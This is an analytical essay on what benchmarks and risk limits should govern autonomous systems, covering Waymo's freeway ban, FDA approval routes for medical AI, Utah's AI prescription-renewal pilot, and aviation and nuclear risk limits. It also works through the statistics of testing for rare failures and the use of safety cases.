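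The clearest support comes from parity in the same situation, which Reed and colleagues propose. A careful driver does not go between cones at speed into a lane where people are working. Waymo's cars did so 24 times in seven months, but that count should not be judged as one driver's record, because the fleet covers far more miles than a person could and almost all of its cars were never involved. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Whether that is fair depends on how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly and how often people drive into closed lanes.

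If the cars turned out to enter closed lanes less often than careful people do, only a stricter standard could justify the ban. California would have to argue that a fault is worse when thousands of cars share it, or that a company must show it can fix a known fault before it continues. The second argument seems stronger here, and it also resembles how an employer might treat a human driver, forgiving a first dangerous mistake but barring the driver from the road for repeating it after retraining.

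Because of the ban, some passengers will take a slower Waymo route through the city, but others will take the freeway in a car with a human driver. If human drivers prove more dangerous on the freeway than Waymo, even counting Waymo's driving in closed lanes, the ban will lead to more injuries for as long as it lasts.

### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful missing figure is the cars' error rate when they meet a closed lane or a stopped school bus. If human drivers illegally pass one stopped bus in 50, Waymo would be better than people with 20 violations in 5,000 encounters (one in 250) but worse with 20 in 500 (one in 25). The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. The school district could use such recordings to count how many human drivers stop and how many do not, and Waymo could supply the number of buses its cars met.

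Highway agencies could do the same for closed lanes by filming a sample of construction zones. They would also need to record each vehicle's speed and distance from workers, since a car that rolls slowly past the first cone is much less dangerous than one that continues at 60 mph. Counting these near misses would give a better estimate of crash risk than waiting for the first death. Once Waymo's cars have driven enough freeway miles, the company could add freeway crash rates for them and for human drivers on the same roads.

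Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants Waymo to show that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Potter reports that this means reliably detecting and responding to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not announced what error rate would count as reliable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can collect evidence while the ban lasts. A convincing test would include closures that Waymo's engineers had not used to develop the fix, because the June update had presumably passed the company's own tests before the cars encountered new closures in the autumn.

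## What must a medical AI be compared with? How regulators approve it

Regulators of driverless cars argue about which human driver to use as the benchmark, but a medical AI can reach patients without anyone comparing it with a clinician. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may compare the AI with an earlier device or a fixed level of accuracy, and it leaves some software unregulated if a clinician can check the reasoning. Researchers also run trials that compare care using AI with ordinary care.

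| Comparison | What the developer or researcher has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier device | The new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale | EyeArt, for eye disease |
| Goal fixed in advance | Accuracy is above a set level | IDx-DR, for eye disease |
| Ordinary care | Results are not worse by more than a set margin | MASAI, a trial of breast screening |
| None | A clinician can review the basis for the advice | Software that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor |

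### Equivalence to an earlier device

Most devices that need FDA review go through 510(k) clearance. The developer names a device already legally on sale and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the developer must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

A new type of device has no predecessor to match. If its risk is low or moderate, the developer can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges the device on its own evidence and sets conditions for all devices of that type. Later devices can claim equivalence to it. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

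According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. In 2020 the FDA cleared a rival, EyeArt, using IDx-DR as the earlier device for comparison.

Equivalence spares each developer from repeating what an earlier one proved, but small losses can add up. If the first system detects 87% of cases and each new one is allowed to be two percentage points worse than the last, the fifth successor could detect only 77%. The FDA can prevent this by setting conditions for the whole type of device. The comparison also doesn't become stricter as technology improves, because a developer may choose to match an old device.

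### A goal fixed in advance: IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition is called diabetic retinopathy, and some patients go blind if they aren't treated in time. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina, without a clinician interpreting them first, and reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist.

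Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Regulators need a goal for each, because a program that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but be useless.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images, and readers at a specialist centre graded them without knowing what the AI had found. The goals were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The researchers could fully analyse 819 people:

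| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR flagged | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not flag | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity was about 87% (173/198). Specificity was 89.5% (556/621), or 90.7% after correcting for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited to get enough cases. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight.

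The statistical test used lower thresholds than the goals. Abràmoff and colleagues only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% goal.

The headline figures also leave out 33 people whose photographs IDx-DR could not use, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower sensitivity to 83%. The ten would not be harmed if the clinic sent everyone with unusable photographs to a specialist, so an acceptance threshold should include a rule for cases the AI cannot answer.

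IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial. An outside firm locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end, so there is much less reason to suspect the company of adjusting the system during the trial.

### Why IDx-DR did not have to beat an ophthalmologist

The trial did not compare IDx-DR with ophthalmologists examining the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. A benchmark set at 33% would have let a system pass while missing about two-thirds of cases. Where human performance is poor or uncertain, a fixed target can be stricter than matching human performance and easier to defend.

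But an ophthalmologist also looks for other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR flagged only five of them, because its makers had not designed it to detect glaucoma. A patient who takes "not detected" to mean their eyes are healthy and skips a full eye examination may be worse off, even if the AI is better than the specialist at detecting diabetic retinopathy.

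For many patients, the realistic alternative to an AI test is no examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. Suppose 100 people have diabetic eye disease and 50 of them see an ophthalmologist. If the ophthalmologist detects 73% of those cases, about 37 people learn that they are ill. If all 100 instead had photographs taken at a routine visit to their family doctor, IDx-DR would flag about 87. The benefit depends on follow-up as well as accuracy, because if only half of those flagged went on to see a specialist, about 44 would reach someone who could treat them.

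### Non-inferiority: the MASAI breast screening trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, a commercial AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

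*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary reading. The trial counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This measure is closer to what matters to patients than agreement with an expert's reading, because a better reading would have caught some of these cancers earlier.

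The researchers used a non-inferiority margin of 20%. The rate with ordinary reading was 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed a rate of up to 2.11 (1.76 × 1.2) with AI-supported reading. To account for chance, the researchers required the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates to lie below 1.20.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
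| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. AusDoc's headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% overstates the result, which is compatible with an 18% increase. The higher sensitivity is better evidence of an improvement, because the difference was statistically significant and the AI did not cause more false alarms.

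### Who should choose the margin?

A 20% margin may seem generous for cancer, since it would allow about 350 extra interval cancers in a programme that screens a million women. Some women might accept that risk if the AI freed radiologists to see patients sooner, as Gommers suggested it could (quoted in AJMC, 2026). Others would not, and there is no statistical way to decide who is right.

Narrowing the margin soon makes a trial impractically large. Even with MASAI's 20% margin, a trial of its size would pass only about one time in four if AI-supported reading were exactly as good as ordinary reading, because chance alone would usually push the upper end of the confidence interval above 1.20. MASAI probably passed because the AI group did better than the control group. For an equally good system to have an 80% chance of passing, the trial would need more than 500,000 women, or nearly two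 million with a 10% margin.

An agent's developer would face the same problem with any rare and serious error. A regulator that requires proof that the agent does nearly as well as its comparator on such errors may in practice be requiring it to do better, since only a better agent is likely to pass a trial of a size the developer can afford.

MASAI also had a stronger human benchmark than many tests of medical AI, because the control group got the two specialist readings that are normal in Sweden. But a radiologist also read every mammogram in the AI group, so the trial supports replacing the second reader with AI for most women and does not show what would happen if the AI read mammograms alone.

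### Software that a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it at all. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body, such as a heart monitor.
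2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

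IDx-DR would fail the first criterion because it analyses images. An AI that renewed prescriptions by itself would fail the third and fourth, because no professional would receive its recommendation or review it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not legally binding, and the criteria have not changed. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion. The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

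For example, a program can recommend a specific antibiotic to a doctor without being regulated as a device if it bases the recommendation on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to identify the infection, FDA (2026) treats it as a device. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can also avoid regulation, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, because the doctor would have too little time to examine the reasoning. Software that advises patients directly remains a device. An official explained at a public briefing in March that language models can qualify for the exemption if they let a clinician review the basis for their advice (transcript in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

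### Is a clinician's review enough?

The exemption sets no minimum accuracy, so a program that is often wrong could meet all four criteria. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation studies so that clinicians can judge the software themselves. Setting no minimum makes sense only if clinicians catch most of the errors. The FDA warns of automation bias and therefore excludes urgent decisions from the exemption. But a family doctor with ten minutes per patient may also have little time to check a language model's reasoning about a non-urgent decision.

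The exemption depends on doctors reviewing the advice. Developers could test whether they do by planting wrong recommendations. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but at the March briefing it had no specific recommendations on what kind would be enough.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance also does not explain how to judge when only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Doctors often disagree about the best treatment, and a developer has an interest in concluding that only one recommendation is appropriate.

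FDA Commissioner Makary said in a video that the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. The next day the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Useful tools may now reach doctors sooner, but developers will have less reason to run trials like the one for IDx-DR if they can put a clinician between the software and the patient.

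### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI agent can eventually renew prescriptions without a clinician. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the country. The agent can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

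*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors review the agent's output for the first 250 patients and the agent must pass some cases to a human. This is a form of staged release. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company, Doctronic, as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The agreement does not exempt Doctronic from FDA requirements, which a state cannot waive.

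After five months, doctors were still reviewing every decision. The agent had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review.

These figures imply that, out of every 100 requests, the agent would have approved six or seven renewals that a doctor questioned. At 10,000 requests a year, that would be about 650. Some might be dangerous, such as renewing a drug that has begun to damage a patient's kidneys. Others might be cases where doctors would disagree about whether to order a blood test first. To distinguish between these, a second doctor could review the same requests without seeing the first doctor's decision or the agent's. If the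 two doctors also agree only 91% of the time, the agent may be about as good as a doctor, but if they agree 99% of the time, it is much worse.

Even perfect agreement between doctors and the agent would not prove much about rare harm. If they agreed on all 250 patients, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1.2%. An error that kills one patient in 10,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of appearing among those 250.

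Some doctors have objected to the pilot. In its account of the safety concerns, ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to Utah's AI office in April. A renewal is sometimes the only time a doctor asks whether a drug still helps, and critics quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) worry about "autonomous medical practice" and a weaker relationship between patients and their doctors.

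Another dispute is about what the agent should know about the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to each patient's existing health record. It weighs the benefits against the information American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. If doctors often renew drugs without seeing the full record, a parity standard would let the agent do so too. But a doctor may skip the record for lack of time, while an agent could read it in seconds, so it seems unreasonable to excuse the agent from reading it.

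What would realistically happen without the agent also matters. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood pressure pills, so refusing a renewal can also do harm. The agent did not recommend renewal for 28% of requests, which is safe only if a clinician deals with those requests promptly.

### What MAI-DxO's 83% does and does not show

Far better test results are available for diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and the physicians, who worked alone, went through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising their diagnoses as results came in.

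| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and online references | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

The study addresses part of an earlier criticism. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that Microsoft's first version compared the AI with 21 generalists who could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. Access to references helped the physicians in the new study, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap with the AI. The comparison still leaves out the specialist teams to whom a hospital would normally refer such difficult patients. The study shows that MAI-DxO is much better than a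 lone generalist at identifying the disease in these cases, which would be valuable where patients can see only a lone generalist.

MAI-DxO's higher diagnostic accuracy does not show that patients would recover more often. Among 100 patients like those in the emergency cases, MAI-DxO would correctly diagnose 33 more than the physicians would. If the physicians would have found the right diagnosis a day later for 20 of those 33, without harm from the delay, and eight others would have had the same treatment anyway, only five patients would be better off. If unnecessary tests or treatments then harmed more than five of the 100, MAI-DxO would harm more patients than it helped.

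Simulated patients also differ from real ones. A case file contains symptoms that a doctor has already noticed and written down. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes have nothing seriously wrong with them. Journals deliberately publish hard, unusual cases, so a system could be excellent at diagnosing those and still look for rare diseases in people who only have indigestion.

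A study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, came somewhat closer to ordinary practice. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency department patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). These patients had already received their care, so the AI's answers could not affect it. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients. *Nature Medicine*'s *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons in the field use simulated cases and do not establish safety in real care.

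### Does beating clinicians in a test justify acting without them?

Those who would approve a medical AI on test results can cite IDx-DR as a good precedent. The FDA authorised it to work without a clinician based only on evidence of its accuracy, not on proof that fewer patients went blind. Doctors, too, qualify largely by passing examinations, and nobody runs a randomised trial of each new doctor. Trials that measure patient outcomes also take years. In the MASAI trial, the first women enrolled in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026. A language model would be obsolete long before such a trial ended.

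But accuracy was enough for IDx-DR because studies had already shown that early detection and treatment of diabetic retinopathy save people's sight. Mistakes were also fairly easy to correct. A false alarm led to an appointment with a specialist, who would examine the patient before treating anything, and most people whose disease the AI missed could be tested again the following year. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that evidence for early detection is lacking for glaucoma and many other eye diseases, so the same accuracy in detecting those would have been weaker evidence that the AI helped patients.

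An AI that diagnoses any disease, or renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, cannot rely on one such proven link. In the Kenyan trial of AI advice to clinicians, expert reviewers preferred the care in the AI group, but patients in that group did not clearly recover more often. The comparison with medical examinations is also incomplete, because new doctors spend years treating patients under supervision before they work alone.

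A regulator could therefore accept accuracy as evidence for a narrow task if good studies link the right answer to better health and someone will catch the worst mistakes. If either condition is missing, it should require outcomes from real patients before the agent works alone. Under this rule, IDx-DR could work alone, while MAI-DxO and Doctronic's agent could only assist clinicians for now.

### Trials that would settle it

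For prescription renewals, Utah could randomly assign eligible patients either to the agent alone or to the usual process, then follow them for six months. The trial should count serious drug reactions, hospital visits and days without medicine, and include patients whom either process refused. If 2% of patients normally have a serious drug-related problem within six months, and the state would accept at most 2.5% with the agent, the trial would need about 25,000 people for an 80% chance of showing that an equally safe agent is not inferior. That is a hundred times the number whose renewals doctors review at the start of the pilot, but a large state or a national insurer could enroll that many.

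A trial of diagnosis could have three groups: patients assessed by a clinician without AI, patients assessed by a clinician who has the AI's advice, and patients assessed by the AI alone, with an emergency doctor ready to step in. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the clinician still adds anything. Researchers could begin with problems that are rarely dangerous and easy to recheck, such as rashes or sore throats, and should decide in advance how much worse a recovery they would accept in the third group. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study cannot show whether patients would do better without a doctor unless the AI's assessment decides how some of them are treated.

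For breast screening, the next trial could have the AI alone clear the mammograms with the lowest risk scores, and compare interval cancers with those under MASAI's arrangement, in which one radiologist reads these mammograms. The trial would have to be very large because few of these women would have cancer. To limit the harm from the AI's mistakes, a radiologist could read the AI-only mammograms a few weeks later. This second reading would show which cancers the AI had missed, but the trial could no longer show what would have happened to women whose mammograms nobody rechecked.

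A developer need not repeat the whole trial for each new version of a model. It could show that the new version does at least as well as the tested one on the same set of difficult cases, then release it to a small share of patients while monitoring their health. To stop small declines in performance from adding up over many updates, the regulator could require every version to match the one in the original trial, not just the previous version.

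## How small a risk is acceptable, and can it be shown in advance?

A trial can show that patients do about as well with a medical AI as with ordinary care, but no affordable trial can show that the AI will almost never kill anyone. Aircraft and nuclear reactor makers have the same problem. One failure can kill hundreds of people, so regulators set fixed limits on how often the worst failures may happen, and engineers have to argue in advance that a design will stay within those limits.

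### Where the older limits came from

In American civil aviation, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces this limit to federal guidance from 1988. Regulators based it on the record of older airliners, which had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system faults in ten million hours. They guessed, in round numbers, that an airliner could have about a hundred different catastrophic faults, and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion hours.

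The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. It wanted people near a plant to bear no significant additional risk. For someone living within a mile, this meant that the chance of being killed outright by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying in any other accident. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer within ten miles. The commission uses these goals to guide its rules and does not make each plant prove that it meets them.

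Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its risk limits in 1988, after the inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that it explain what level of risk was tolerable. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs at the time. The executive made the public's limit ten times stricter because the public has the risk imposed on it.

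European railways use the relative standard *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the old one. German engineers have an alternative that looks more absolute. It takes the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, which is the lowest of any age group at about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of that.

| | Limit | Starting point |
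|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | One catastrophic failure of each kind in a billion flight hours | Accident record of earlier airliners |
| US nuclear power | 0.1% added to existing risks | Americans' other risks of death |
| Britain, intolerable | Above 1 in 10,000 a year for the public | A tenth of the risk in the most dangerous jobs |
| Britain, broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million a year | A risk too small to matter beside those of daily life |
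| European railways | No more risk than the existing system | The existing system |

All of these are therefore comparisons with the status quo, though only the railway principle is explicitly one. None is a comparison with a person doing the same job. The aviation limit comes closest, because it requires a new machine to match the old ones, but regulators set the requirement as a fixed number. A fixed number avoids a changing baseline but can go out of date, and flying is now much safer than when regulators chose theirs.

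An insurer could use the aviation method for its AI claims agent. Suppose its records show that clerks make a mistake that ruins a customer once in ten million claims, and its engineers can think of 20 ways the agent could make such a mistake. The insurer would then limit each way to one in 200 million claims. But it would need records of ruinous mistakes by clerks and a complete list of the ways an agent could make them.

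### Risks that people choose and risks that others impose

Some research supports the British distinction between workers and the public. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the deaths per hour from various activities with their economic benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them, such as electricity generation. His method assumes that society has already settled on risks it finds acceptable.

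Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested that assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, so current risk levels are a poor guide to what people find acceptable. They allowed more risk when an activity was voluntary, but also when the risk was familiar, well understood and under the person's own control. Lack of choice was therefore only one of several reasons for strictness, and regulations should not adopt Starr's factor of 1,000.

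Someone who asks an AI agent to book a holiday has chosen to use it, but a claimant has not chosen the insurer's agent and probably does not understand or control it. This supports a stricter limit for the claims agent than for the travel agent. It is a weaker reason to hold the claims agent to a stricter limit than the insurer's clerks, because the claimant did not choose the clerk either.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

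Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an agent fails less often than some limit, *d*. If the true failure rate were exactly *d*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be

(1 − d)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − d), which is very close to 3/d when *d* is small.

| Limit | Trials needed, with no failures | Expert time at five minutes a trial |
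|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

A large company could afford to test an agent against a limit of 1 in 10,000, since 2,500 hours of testing is less than two years' work for one person. At 1 in a million, the testing would take one person well over a century.

Agents that are safe enough will often fail such a test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks is twice as safe as a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. An agent ten times as safe as the limit has a 74% chance. The regulator could allow one failure, but the company would then have to run about 47,000 trials.

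Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's driverless mileage had almost reached that total by June 2026, but only because the company was already carrying passengers.

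The formula gives three billion flight hours for aviation's limit, which a thousand aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years to complete. Nobody has tested an airliner for that long before release, and aircraft makers rely on a different kind of evidence.

### Updates and shared errors

The formula assumes that the deployed agent is the same one that was tested. If the insurer's supplier updates the model four times a year, a strict regulator would require 120,000 checks a year instead of 30,000.

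The insurer could test an update with less work by running the new version on the same 30,000 claims and having experts check only the decisions that changed. If 5% changed, the experts would have 1,500 decisions to check, which would take 125 hours. The result would be as good as a new test provided the old claims still resembled current ones and the supplier had not used them to improve the model. The second condition gets harder to guarantee each time the supplier learns which claims its model got wrong.

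Correlated errors weaken the test more. If all 30,000 test claims come from one month, even a correlation of 0.001 in the beta-binomial model would let an agent with a long-run error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 pass about 71% of the time instead of 5%. A test with no errors would then rule out only error rates above about 1 in 1,150.

Tests can show that a failure is rare, but not that it is impossible. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity's agent that handles donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. If the tests are independent and realistic, the charity can be 95% confident that the agent leaks data in fewer than 3 in 10,000 cases. To conclude that the agent cannot leak confidential records, the charity would have to remove the agent's access to them.

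### What a safety case adds

Aircraft makers combine evidence about individual components. Engineers can test whether a flight computer fails as rarely as once in a thousand hours, and if three such computers fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

A safety case can use this reasoning for an AI agent. Suppose the insurer's agent picks the wrong database once in 1,000 deletions. A separate program that should block the deletion misses one in 1,000 of these mistakes, and the backup fails once in 100 times. If the three failures are independent, the company will permanently lose a live database once in 100 million deletions. Showing that directly would take 300 million trials, but testing each part separately would take about 6,300 in total.

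The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose that before one deletion in 100,000, somebody has wrongly labelled the live database as old, and the label causes both the agent and the checking program to make the same mistake. The company will then lose a live database about once in ten million deletions, ten times as often as it calculated. A good safety case has to include a search for such common causes and criticism from people who did not build the system.

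Software that works as specified can still crash an aircraft if its designers made a wrong assumption. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a 2011 claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. Since 2011, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners have crashed, killing 346 people, after software that was working as specified repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

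Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers only a given context. Long explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then state the conditions in which it will operate, and that they usually consider its intended use and not deliberate attacks. For the claims agent, they would have to decide whether the clerk who approves large payments is part of the system. If so, the company has to show that the clerk catches mistakes. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these methods to highly capable AI.

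OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Westover argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. He expects companies under commercial pressure to get approval for weak arguments and carry on as before.

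Westover's objection applies most strongly to a model that might find ways around its safeguards. It applies less to an agent that issues refunds through a payment system with a $200 limit, because the safety case can rely on the payment system without having to explain the model.

### A public limit and an engineer's proof

In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed that a public authority first decide the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. They compare setting δ to setting a speed limit, which society does knowing that some people will still die in crashes. The developer would then have to prove that the system's failure rate is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl argue that no major AI law or framework now states acceptable risk as a number.

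Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit on the failure rate, one in a billion per hour, and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. If glare is present 10% of the time, a failure rate of five in a billion per hour during glare uses up half of that limit.

The proof depends on two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which treat the AI as a black box. RoMA works as follows:

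1. It takes a photograph that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, it records the highest score that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and tries to transform them if they do not.
4. It uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.

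gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

On a small network of 300 neurons for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. An error of that size is harmless when the answer is about 94%, but it is far too large for measuring a failure rate of one in a billion. That rate lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and a sample of a few thousand altered photographs cannot show whether the curve still fits that far out.

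gRoMA's margin for error is also very demanding. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires at least

ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

samples, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 billion billion photographs. Even for a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, it is 150 million, compared with 30,000 under the 3/d rule for simple pass-or-fail tests. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that safe systems might fail because of it. They present the braking example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real system.

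For office agents, the larger problem is that the certificate does not cover how often the system is wrong to begin with. RoMA starts from cases the system gets right and measures whether the answers stay correct when the input changes slightly. An agent that always misread a certain flood clause could therefore still get a good result. Levy and Perl add that language models often fail the bell-curve check when the altered copies contain typing errors, and that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range.

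But their division of labour does not depend on these tools. A regulator could set a public limit for the claims agent and accept either a safety case or 30,000 ordinary trials as proof that the agent meets it.

### The limits AI developers set for themselves

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. When a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be and who might cause it. An insurer could not use a capability threshold to work out how often an agent will wrongly refuse a claim.

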